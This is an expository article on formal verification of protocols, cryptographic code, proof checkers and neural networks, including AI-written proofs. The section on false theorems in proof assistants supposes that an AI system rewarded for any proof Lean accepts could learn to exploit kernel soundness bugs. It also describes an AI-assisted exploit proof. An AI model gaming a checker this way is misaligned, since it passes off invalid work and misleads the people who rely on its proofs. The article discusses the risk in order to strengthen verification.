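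The handshake has four messages. After receiving the third, the device installs the key, sends the fourth message and starts encrypting data. It encrypts each packet by XORing it with a stream of bits calculated from the key and a packet counter, which starts again whenever the device installs a key. If the fourth message gets lost, the router sends the third one again. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message. When the repeated third message arrives, the device installs the same key again and resets the counter, so it encrypts new packets with bits that it has already used. If k is the repeated stream, and m₁ and m₂ are two packets encrypted with it, the attacker can calculate

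(m₁ XOR k) XOR (m₂ XOR k) = m₁ XOR m₂.

Much of the content of network packets is predictable. An attacker who can guess m₁ learns m₂ without ever learning the key.

The 2005 model covered how the two sides agree on a key but not when a device installs it, so it couldn't represent a key being installed twice. The problem was worse in some versions of Android and Linux, which erased the key from memory after first using it and so installed a key of all zeros the second time.

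Software updates now stop devices from reinstalling a key already in use. In 2020 Cremers and colleagues published a Tamarin model of WPA2 that includes packet counters and key installation, the step that KRACK exploited. They proved that these countermeasures prevent the attacks, though the proof again covers only the events in its model.

### Proving that cryptographic code follows the standard

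A correct protocol can also fail because of mistakes in its software. Two TLS flaws made public in 2014 were in the software, not in the protocol's design. Researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a missing bounds check in the OpenSSL library that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including private keys. Apple fixed a repeated line in its TLS code that had caused devices to skip the check on a server's signature.

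HACL*, a library that Jean-Karim Zinzindohoué and colleagues presented in 2017, includes proofs about the code for individual cryptographic algorithms. It is written in F*, a language with refinement types, and the type checker confirms that each function stays within its arrays and returns the result the algorithm's specification requires. Secret numbers have an abstract type, and code outside that type can't compare them or use them as array positions, so a program that branches on a secret doesn't compile. A tool then removes the proofs and produces ordinary C, which leaves the C compiler in the trusted computing base. Firefox began using code from HACL* in 2017, and Python now uses it for its standard hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints.

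This method requires programmers to write the library in F*, but Microsoft wanted to verify SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in a language its engineers already use for production code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) starts from Rust code written for speed, which a tool called Aeneas translates into mathematical functions in Lean. For example, a Rust function might use a mutable reference to add 1 to a number stored elsewhere. The Lean version takes the number and returns either the new value or an error if the addition overflows. The translation can be this simple because Rust's borrowing rules prevent other code from reading or changing the number while the function runs. In C, two pointers might refer to the same number, so the translation would have to keep track of memory.

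Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the team turns the published standard for an algorithm into a formal specification, then compares the translated Rust code with it in a proof. Ho and colleagues used 237,000 lines of Lean to verify 16,700 lines of Rust that implement post-quantum algorithms on x86 and Arm processors. The code never causes a memory error or a panic, and it computes what the standard requires. AI agents wrote the proofs without human help, but experts had to design and review the formal versions of the standards and of some special processor instructions.

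That is about 14 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with 23 for seL4, although cryptographic algorithms and kernels are very different programs. The theorem covers the translated version, so the correctness of the running code also depends on Aeneas and the Rust compiler. None of the three proved properties concerns timing. The proof also doesn't show that the algorithms are secure, which still depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

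### AlphaProof Code and Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof that connects a protocol's security properties with compiled code. Its researchers used AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, to verify libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol by any method. Earlier teams had verified implementations of major protocols, including the TLS implementation miTLS in 2013, but they wrote that code with verification in mind.

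Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model first wrote Lean definitions of what each Arm instruction does and how a Linux program uses memory and calls the operating system. Researchers and agents then wrote the security specifications, and human experts reviewed all of them. About 1.2 million lines of Lean contain the reasoning about Signal's protocol. Another 5.3 million prove, instruction by instruction, that the compiled library does what the specification requires. Because the proof covers machine code, it doesn't depend on the Rust compiler being correct.

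The proved properties include the secrecy of messages, the authentication of both sides, and protection when an attacker steals some of the keys. Signal calculates a new key for every message in a way that nobody can reverse, so someone who steals the current key can't use it to read earlier messages. The two sides also keep mixing new secrets into their keys, so an attacker who copied the keys once and then lost access to the phone eventually can't read new messages. The protocol can't stop an attacker who still has access to the phone from copying the new keys too.

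Lean checked the 6.5 million lines of proof, so people don't have to read them. But according to Libnanews, the result also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description being correct. This is 0.4% of the total, but three times as long as seL4's C code. The agents also marked about 1% of the codebase for people to examine.

To test the specifications, the researchers took a separate copy of the code and reintroduced two bugs that Signal had already fixed. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove it secure, which might only mean that the agents had missed a valid proof. The proofs also show that the specifications exclude these two bugs, though they may allow others. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they examined.

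The project took four weeks, and DeepMind says that such work has historically taken expert teams years. But Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado de* (2026) reports that the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. Signal Shot, a public project that began in April 2026, aims to verify the protocol and eventually the entire app in Lean.

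### What the Signal proof leaves out

The proof assumes that the basic cryptographic functions, such as encryption, are secure. This assumption can't be avoided, because nobody knows how to prove that the underlying mathematical problems are hard. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* notes that the researchers also did not verify the code for these functions. Verifying it is possible, since HACL* and SymCrypt have proofs for this kind of code, but those proofs don't cover the functions in libsignal.

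Clubic also reports that the proof covers conversations between two people on one device each, and excludes group chats and some of the protections against quantum computers. The team verified a Linux build of libsignal with a small amount of supporting code. The copy inside a phone's app may contain different machine code, although DeepMind describes the proof as reaching the exact code that runs on devices. Tom's Hardware calls the proof complete but concedes that it probably wouldn't catch malicious code elsewhere in the app that copied messages.

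Each new version of libsignal will also require someone to recheck the proof and perhaps repair it. Signal already rechecks proofs on a smaller scale. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs for the core of Signal's newer post-quantum code that run automatically whenever an engineer changes that code. If a change breaks an invariant and might cause a panic, the engineer sees an error.

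DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. They wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". According to Infobae, one of them, Swarat Chaudhuri, told Wired that the team doesn't want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs unsupervised, and that the method is still far from working on all software. Google hasn't disclosed what the project cost, so the saving in time may not mean an equal saving in money.

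## Errors in specifications, checkers and unproved code

Hardware faults such as Rowhammer can make a system violate a property that was correctly proved, but verified systems have also failed because of mistakes in software and in proofs. The specification may omit something that people wanted, unverified code next to the verified part may contain a bug, or the checker may accept a proof or program that it should reject. Researchers have documented cases of all three problems, and each needs a different remedy.

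### Specifications that the wrong program satisfies

Suppose a programmer wants to verify a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that no item in the output is larger than the next one:

out[i] ≤ out[i + 1], for every item that has a next item.

If the specification for a sorting function requires only that neighbouring items be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the list has no neighbouring items to compare. A proof assistant would correctly accept the proof. If the programmer also requires the output to be as long as the input, the function can return a list of zeros. If every item in the output must also come from the input, the function can turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 1]. The specification also has to require that each value appears equally often in both lists.

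One way to check the finished specification is to prove that it allows only one output for each input. This one does, because two sorted lists with the same numbers in the same quantities must be identical. But if the function sorts a bank's payments by date, the proof fails, because two payments made on the same day can go in either order. The order could matter to a customer with an empty account, who would be briefly overdrawn if a £50 withdrawal came before that day's £50 deposit.

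Preconditions can also contain errors. If a precondition requires x to be both above 10 and below 5, no input satisfies it, so every program meets the specification.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a gap in the specification of IronFleet, a Microsoft project that built verified distributed systems. One of its servers was supposed to carry out each client's request exactly once, but the specification did not require this, so a version that carried out a request twice could also have passed verification. The proof of Rabia, a protocol by which computers agree on a value, was split between two tools, Ivy and Rocq. Researchers who moved the proof into a single tool found a mismatch between invariants that neither Ivy nor Rocq had detected.

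Even a good specification may not describe the code that people run. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. It consists of a research paper, a formal protocol in Lean and a working program. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team doesn't promise that all three agree, and someone has to read the Lean statements to check. FlashProve has a slow verifier in Lean, with a soundness theorem, and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but the evidence that the C++ verifier is correct comes only from such tests.

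### The debate over AI-written specifications

The seL4 veterans Andronick and Klein warn that AI-written specifications can give a false sense of security. The risk is greatest when one model writes the code, the specification and the proof, because if it misunderstands what the user wants, it can make the same mistake in all three and the proof will still succeed.

A model can also infer a specification from existing code, but the specification may then include the code's bugs as intended behaviour. If the model reads the version of the bank's transfer function that accepts negative amounts, it could write a specification that allows them and then prove that the function meets that specification.

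The main argument for having models write specifications anyway is that most software has none and few people know how to write them. Human experts also leave things out, as they did in the WPA2 proof that missed the KRACK attack.

Anthropic's experiment with 21 known bugs suggests that models are getting better at inferring what code is supposed to do, but still find far fewer bugs when they have to infer it than when they are told. Besides informal proofs, the researchers tried code review by an AI agent, Help Net Security reports. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs this way from the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers also supplied the invariant. A newer model, Mythos 5.2, found 15 from the source code alone. It may have remembered some of them from training, but it found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised when asked about them directly. The older Claude Opus 4.5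 found one of those nine.

Human review is easier when the specification is short. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that when the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library examined the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, they checked that the code stated the right hypothesis. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, so mathematicians can check the statement without reading the proof. Signal's library, like most programs, has longer requirements. Metz also says that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

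### Bugs in the code around a proof

Fonseca's team also studied Chapar and Verdi, which, like IronFleet, had machine-checked proofs about software that runs on several computers and keeps their data consistent. The team read and tested the code of all three projects and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shims, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications and two in verification tools. The team found no mistakes in how the verified code carried out its protocols.

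Many of the bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's proof assumed that the network delivers each packet at most once, but its shim sent packets in a way that can deliver duplicates, which could make the data inconsistent. A server built with Verdi treated any failure to open its saved data as meaning that no data existed, so it could silently lose that data if it restarted while the operating system was short of resources. The team then wrote a tool to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

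A more recent example is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data,

for any data smaller than one gigabyte. On its own, this theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

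Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent look for vulnerabilities in the program, as he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent would give up if it knew the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105.8 million times. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as allocating memory.

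When a program asks for an array of n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. It stores the sum as a 64-bit number, so a result of 2⁶⁴ or more wraps around and starts again from zero. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime calculates

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) − 2⁶⁴ = 23.

It therefore allocates about 23 bytes, and the program reads a file into that space as if it could hold n bytes. An attacker can trigger this with a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gives the largest possible size for its contents. The bug was in every version of Lean up to April 2026, when Gopinathan reported it.

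The fuzzers also found a bug in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP headers, about which no theorems had been proved. The code requests as much memory as the header specifies without checking the size first, so a file with a listed size of several exabytes makes the program crash. The same missing check let the attacker's huge number reach the runtime.

The fuzzers found no bugs in the verified code, but this is weaker evidence for its theorems than it seems. The fuzzers searched for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, verified or not. They would probably not have detected wrong text from the decompressor. The Csmith tests of CompCert compared outputs, so they are better evidence that a correctness proof works.

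### False theorems in proof assistants

Proof assistants have a statement called False, which should have no proof. In ordinary logic, anyone who can prove False can prove anything, including both that a program never crashes and that it always crashes. Nearly every major proof assistant has had a bug that allowed a proof of False. Rocq's developers keep a public list of the ones found in Rocq.

People found several such bugs in Lean in 2026, some of them with the help of AI. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a machine-checked "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which nobody had settled. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that Kumar used AI to produce his proof, which exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. On 28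 July Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

The bug involved types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree that consists of a list of smaller trees. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the kernel's handling of some of these types bypassed the type checker. Kumar's proof also got past nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the proof exploited a different one in it.

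Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug six days earlier. Patrick Hulin found it with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean proof can include programs that help construct it. According to Lean (2026), such a program, if malicious, could use the bug to make the kernel accept a false theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks were already possible. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest, did not have this weakness. The notes for a later Lean release list more soundness bugs, some of which could let a false proof past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker.

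A proof checker can also accept a false proof without a kernel bug if the proof relies on the compiler. Lean's native_decide command proves a statement by compiling and running code that tests it. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits exploits a string function whose compiled code disagreed with its definition. When the function was asked for one byte at an enormous position in a text, its definition gave an empty string but its compiled code returned the entire text. Lean's ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the result was empty, and native_decide proved that it wasn't. The firm derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction. A careful reader could have spotted the problem, because Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and the list for this one included an extra axiom from native_decide.

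Automatic solvers have had soundness bugs too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a popular solver. The bug could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. TBTL found and fixed the bug while testing its own verification tool.

These bugs matter more now that AI systems write so many proofs. Metz describes how such systems learn to write Lean through trial and error. If training rewards every proof that Lean accepts, a proof that exploits a kernel bug earns the same reward as a valid one, and a system that makes enough attempts might find such a bug.

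### Bugs in the eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler

Linux's eBPF verifier and Rust's compiler check programs directly, and neither has a complete proof of its own soundness. A verifier bug from 2022, CVE-2022-23222, could give an attacker access to the kernel's memory. Some functions that eBPF programs can call return either a pointer or null, which is the number 0. A program could receive null in register A, copy it to register B, add 1 to B, and then test whether A was null. On the branch where A was null, the verifier treated B as 0 too, although it was really 1. If the program then multiplied B by 1,000 and used the result as a position in a buffer, the verifier calculated position 0 and allowed the access, but the processor used position 1,000.

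In December 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers had found more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier and several dozen type-safety issues in the Rust compiler. They used informal proofs, as in the experiment with known bugs, where the proofs did best when the model knew the invariant in advance. The method may have worked well here because the invariant for a checker is clearly that it should never accept an unsafe program.

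One of the Rust bugs let a program written entirely in safe Rust access freed memory, according to Help Net Security, and Rust's maintainers were working on a fix when Anthropic published its findings. Some bugs in a checker only make it reject safe programs, so the count of 100 doesn't measure how many ways there are to attack Linux. But the kernel runs whatever the verifier accepts, so a single serious bug may be enough to allow an attack.

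Anthropic also found a flaw in Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's firmware before the chip runs it. The flaw could have let unverified firmware run, and Caliptra's developers have since fixed it. Any proof about software on such a chip would have assumed that this check worked.

### Defences against these errors

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and may have more. Lean's kernel, however, contains the rules for defining types such as lists and trees, including those Kumar exploited. Isabelle constructs these types outside its kernel from simpler rules, so a mistake in the construction would normally make a valid proof fail instead of letting a false one pass.

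Another defence is to check each proof with several independent programs. Makarius, Isabelle's main developer, called in a mailing-list exchange with Paulson for a separately maintained checker written in a different programming language. Using several checkers works well against accidents, but less well against somebody who, like Kumar, is looking for a proof that exploits a different bug in each one.

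The same limit applies to checkers for programs. Gerhorst et al. (2025), in *Mitigating Bugs in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, consider requiring programmers to write eBPF programs in safe Rust, so that Rust's compiler checks them before Linux's verifier does. They also outline an attack that combines the 2022 verifier bug with a known Rust bug that lets safe code treat a value of one type as a value of any other type. The attacker has to find a single program that exploits both bugs, which is harder than exploiting only one.

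Proofs about machine code, like those by Anthropic and Theorem, can cover the runtime as well as the program. A similar attempt to prove that lean-zip never overflows a buffer would have failed at the runtime's faulty addition, exposing the bug. But these proofs are long. A typical one in the Anthropic and Theorem project takes about 600,000 lines, according to РБК-Украина.

None of these measures would reveal a weak specification, but planting bugs can. DeepMind's researchers, for example, put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. For the sorting function, a programmer could try to prove that a version returning an empty list meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak. This method finds only the kinds of mistake that someone thinks to plant, though an AI model could suggest many more than a person would have time to.

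### How far proofs reduce risk

Failures in verified systems cluster outside the proved code. None of the 16 bugs in the Fonseca study was in the verified protocol code, and the records of CompCert and seL4 show much the same pattern. This is good evidence that proofs remove the errors they cover. But the pattern is partly a matter of definition. If verified code does something harmful that its specification allows, such as processing a customer's payment twice, researchers count this as an error in the specification, although the harm to the customer is the same.

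A fairer test would compare all failures in a verified system with all failures in a similar unverified one. The Csmith study came closest because it tested whole compilers, including the unverified parts of CompCert. The three systems in the Fonseca study were research projects, so their shims may have had more bugs than a commercial product's would. The study is therefore better evidence of where these systems' remaining bugs were than of how many to expect in other systems.

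Proofs also give attackers a reason to target unproved code. The attack on lean-zip avoided the verified decompressor and used a header field that nobody had checked. Reviewers benefit too, because they can concentrate on less code, but many programs may share that code. The overflow in Lean's runtime affected every Lean program that allocated an array of bytes, and fixing it protects all of them once their developers update.

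For proofs written in good faith, kernel bugs are probably the least serious of these problems. After Lean's developers fixed the kernel, anyone could recheck old proofs with the new version, and a proof that had not relied on the bug would still pass. Rechecking doesn't help with a weak specification, because the proof is valid and every checker should accept it. Someone has to notice that the specification permits behaviour nobody wanted, as Fonseca's team did with the server that could carry out a request twice.

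## Proving properties of trained neural networks

A neural network calculates its output through a long series of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. A trained network is therefore an ordinary program, and researchers can prove theorems about it, although finding a theorem worth proving is harder.

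### Why weights don't come with a specification

A sorting function can be specified completely, but nobody has a comparable specification for recognising pedestrians. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask how to specify a module that does this in a self-driving car, and suggest that writing a specification may be impossible for some tasks. Developers train a network on thousands of labelled photographs because they can't define what counts as a pedestrian in an image.

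The weights determine the network's behavior but don't specify what that behavior should be. A programmer creates a variable called "balance" for a purpose that an invariant can refer to, but individual weights have no such purpose. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) compares a trained network to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a person would be unlikely to write.

The correct behaviour also depends on the job. In Wing's example, a system that identifies cars on the road should ignore a dent in a car's side, but a system that inspects new cars at a factory should not.

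### Local robustness

Researchers have mostly studied the property that a small change to the input should not change the label, which can be stated without defining what a pedestrian is. Networks often violate this property. Wing cites a case in which adding noise to an image of a harmless skin lesion made a classifier label it malignant.

A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if

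for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x).

The distance is often the largest change to any single value. A colour image stores three brightness values per pixel, usually from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 allows every value to change by up to two levels at once. A 32 × 32 image has 3,072 values. Even if they can change only by whole levels, up to 5³⁰⁷² images lie within this distance, far too many to test.

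A classifier scores each label and outputs the one with the highest score. To prove robustness, a verifier must show that the current label's score stays above every other label's throughout the region. It therefore needs a lower bound on the difference between the current label's score and each other label's score.

### Interval bound propagation

Suppose a very small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and calculates

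h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

y = h₂ − h₁.

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Let y be the difference between two scores, so the label stays the same as long as y is positive.

Interval bound propagation calculates a range for each quantity in turn. If both inputs are between 0.4 and 0.6:

1. x₁ − x₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ is between 0 and 0.2.
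2. x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is between 0.3 and 0.7, and so is h₂.
3. y is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and at most 0.7 − 0 = 0.7.

This proves that y is positive for all infinitely many inputs in the region, and it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

If the inputs can instead be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, h₁ is between 0 and 0.4 and h₂ is between 0.1 and 0.9. The range for y is then −0.3 to 0.9, which is too wide to prove the property. But y is never below 0.1 in this region. It could reach −0.3 only if h₂ were 0.1, which requires both inputs to be 0.3, and h₁ were 0.4, which requires x₁ to be 0.7. The method doesn't detect this conflict because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently.

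The method is sound because the true value always lies within the calculated range, but incomplete because it fails to prove some true statements. The eBPF verifier rejected a safe program for the same reason when it failed to track how i and 15 − i are related. The problem is worse in deep networks because each layer can widen the ranges further.

Linear bounds keep some of the connection. When z is between −0.4 and 0.4, ReLU(z) is never more than 0.5z + 0.2, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. This gives an upper bound for h₁ in terms of the inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is always positive here, h₂ is equal to it. Combining the two gives

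y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.7,

which is at least −0.1 in the larger region. That is better than −0.3, but it still isn't a proof. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) acknowledges that methods like these can make "stupid mistakes", but says they work well in practice.

### Exact methods and their cost

An exact method can treat the two sides of a ReLU as separate cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Both expressions are at least 0.1 when the inputs are at least 0.3, which completes the proof.

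Each uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases, so k of them can produce 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when k is 300. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which avoids examining most of them. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex first ignores the ReLUs and looks for a solution to the linear part of the problem. It then tries to repair any ReLU whose output is wrong for its input, and splits the problem into two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

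Katz's team also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most experts think none exists. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For example, suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and a puzzle requires "a or c or not b". The neuron

ReLU(b − a − c)

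outputs 1 when this requirement fails and 0 when it holds. A network that adds up one such neuron for each requirement can output 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. Further neurons rule out inputs that are neither 0 nor 1.

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, uses 100 networks of this type to look for errors in verifiers. Half encode puzzles that have a solution and the rest encode puzzles that have none, so the organisers know every answer in advance (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

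Reluplex's main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five possible outputs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. One property requires that the network must never output "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers a range of flight situations, not just small changes to one. People can specify the correct behaviour for these networks because the inputs are physical quantities with known meanings.

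The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu checks.

### Branch and bound

Most of the best verifiers now combine quick bounds with case splitting. They calculate a bound for the whole region and, if it doesn't prove the property, split the region in two and try again on each part. In the small network, the linear bound of −0.1 fails, but after one split on h₁ the bound for each half is 0.1.

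The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois, improves both steps. ReLU(z) is never less than αz for any α between 0 and 1, so any such line can serve as a lower bound. The tool repeatedly adjusts these slopes to raise the final bound. Its β method includes the condition created by each split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, when calculating the bounds. A GPU can process many of the resulting cases at once.

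With enough time, branch and bound can settle any question about a ReLU network, if rounding is ignored. In practice, verifiers often reach their time limit and report that the answer is unknown.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks but does not provide certainty. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published the standard version in 2019. They add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every input value, and run the original network on many noisy copies of the same image. The most frequent label is the output of a new, "smoothed" classifier.

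Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, A. Let pB be an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change within a distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

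The formula holds because moving the image a distance d only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), and the probability of its nearest rival rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). These two probabilities are equal when d = R. The argument does not use the network's internal structure, so it applies to a network of any size.

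However, nobody can calculate the true probabilities for a large network, so they have to be estimated from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get label A, we can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5 and pB set to 1 − pA, the radius is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get label A, the radius rises only to 1.91. At this confidence level, there is up to a 1 in 1,000 chance that unlucky samples make the estimate of pA too high and the certificate wrong. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and it applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs of the original network for each answer.

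Cohen's team used smoothing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their classifier was correct and had a certificate for a distance of 0.5 on 49% of the test images. By 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71% by first removing the noise with a second network. But the distance is Euclidean, which combines the changes to all the values. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input alters each value by only about a third of one brightness level.

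### Guarantees built into the architecture

Designers can also choose a network's structure so that a property holds whatever weights training produces. The property then needs no separate verification, apart from the effects of rounding.

A monotone network never lowers its output when an input rises. This is useful for a network that estimates how many rows a database query will return, since a broader query should never get a smaller estimate. Competition entrants prove this property for finished networks, but a designer can guarantee it by making every weight non-negative. No layer's outputs then fall when its inputs rise, so the whole network's output doesn't either. With ReLUs alone, however, such a network can't represent a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, so designers use other activation functions as well.

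In a Lipschitz-bounded network with constant L, moving the input a distance d changes the output by at most L × d. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a limit for the whole network. In the small network, each of the two layers can increase a distance by a factor of at most √2, and a ReLU can't increase it at all, so L is at most 2. At the input (0.5, 0.5), y is 0.5, so y stays positive within a distance of 0.25. That distance can't be any larger, because y is 0 at (0.5, 0.25). In an ordinary deep network, the product of the layer limits is usually far too large to be useful. Designers therefore restrict each layer's limit to about 1 during training, which tends to reduce accuracy.

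A projection layer replaces the network's output with the nearest value in an allowed set. Suppose a network plans electricity production and a generator must produce between 10 and 50 megawatts. If the network outputs 60, the projection layer changes it to 50. To satisfy several linear constraints at once, the layer has to solve a small optimisation problem. Projection is much harder for the equations that balance power across a grid, because they are nonlinear. It also doesn't ensure a good output, since 50 megawatts is allowed but may still be the wrong amount.

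### VNN-COMP 2026 and certified accuracy

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools took part in the latest competition. In the main track, α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. A simple baseline, which tried an attack and then linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

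These percentages don't show how easy it is to verify networks in general, because the people who proposed the problems chose which ones to include. Some proposers removed problems that were too easy, and most of the networks were small by current standards. The largest had 138 million weights, but it was used in only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel.

Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, came second. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from Vibecheck, one from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, but they may miss some false proofs because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One set of problems therefore contains hidden counterexamples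 that ordinary attacks rarely find. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel does.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. For one of the competition's benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with recent methods and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 has small images in 10 categories, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger ones in 200.

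| Image set | Maximum change per value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

Kaulen describes these classifiers as state of the art for certified robustness. Ordinary networks can exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so making robustness provable substantially reduces accuracy. Part of the loss comes from the training method, which uses interval bounds to find weights that are easier to verify but often worse at recognising images.

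Verification time also limits what can be proved. A wider CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 60.28% at 2/255, but the verifier timed out on another 14.33% of images, so the true figure could be as high as about 75%.

### Transformers and language models

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which is harder to verify than simpler networks because its attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. The layers in simpler networks multiply their inputs by fixed weights.

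Suppose q and k are two such quantities, each between 0 and 1. Their product is at most q and at most k. If q is 0.9 and k is 0.1, the product is 0.09, so k is a much tighter upper bound than q. An earlier method used the same one of these two bounds every time. The smaller of q and k is always at least as good as either one, but it isn't a linear bound, and if we keep both options at every multiplication, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of multiplications.

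Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, rewrite the smaller of the two as

q − ReLU(q − k).

The researchers can then use the linear bounds that others developed for ReLUs. They tested this method on 10 transformers that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a compact language model. It was more precise than the earlier method on most of 1,400 tasks, but it took longer. They describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

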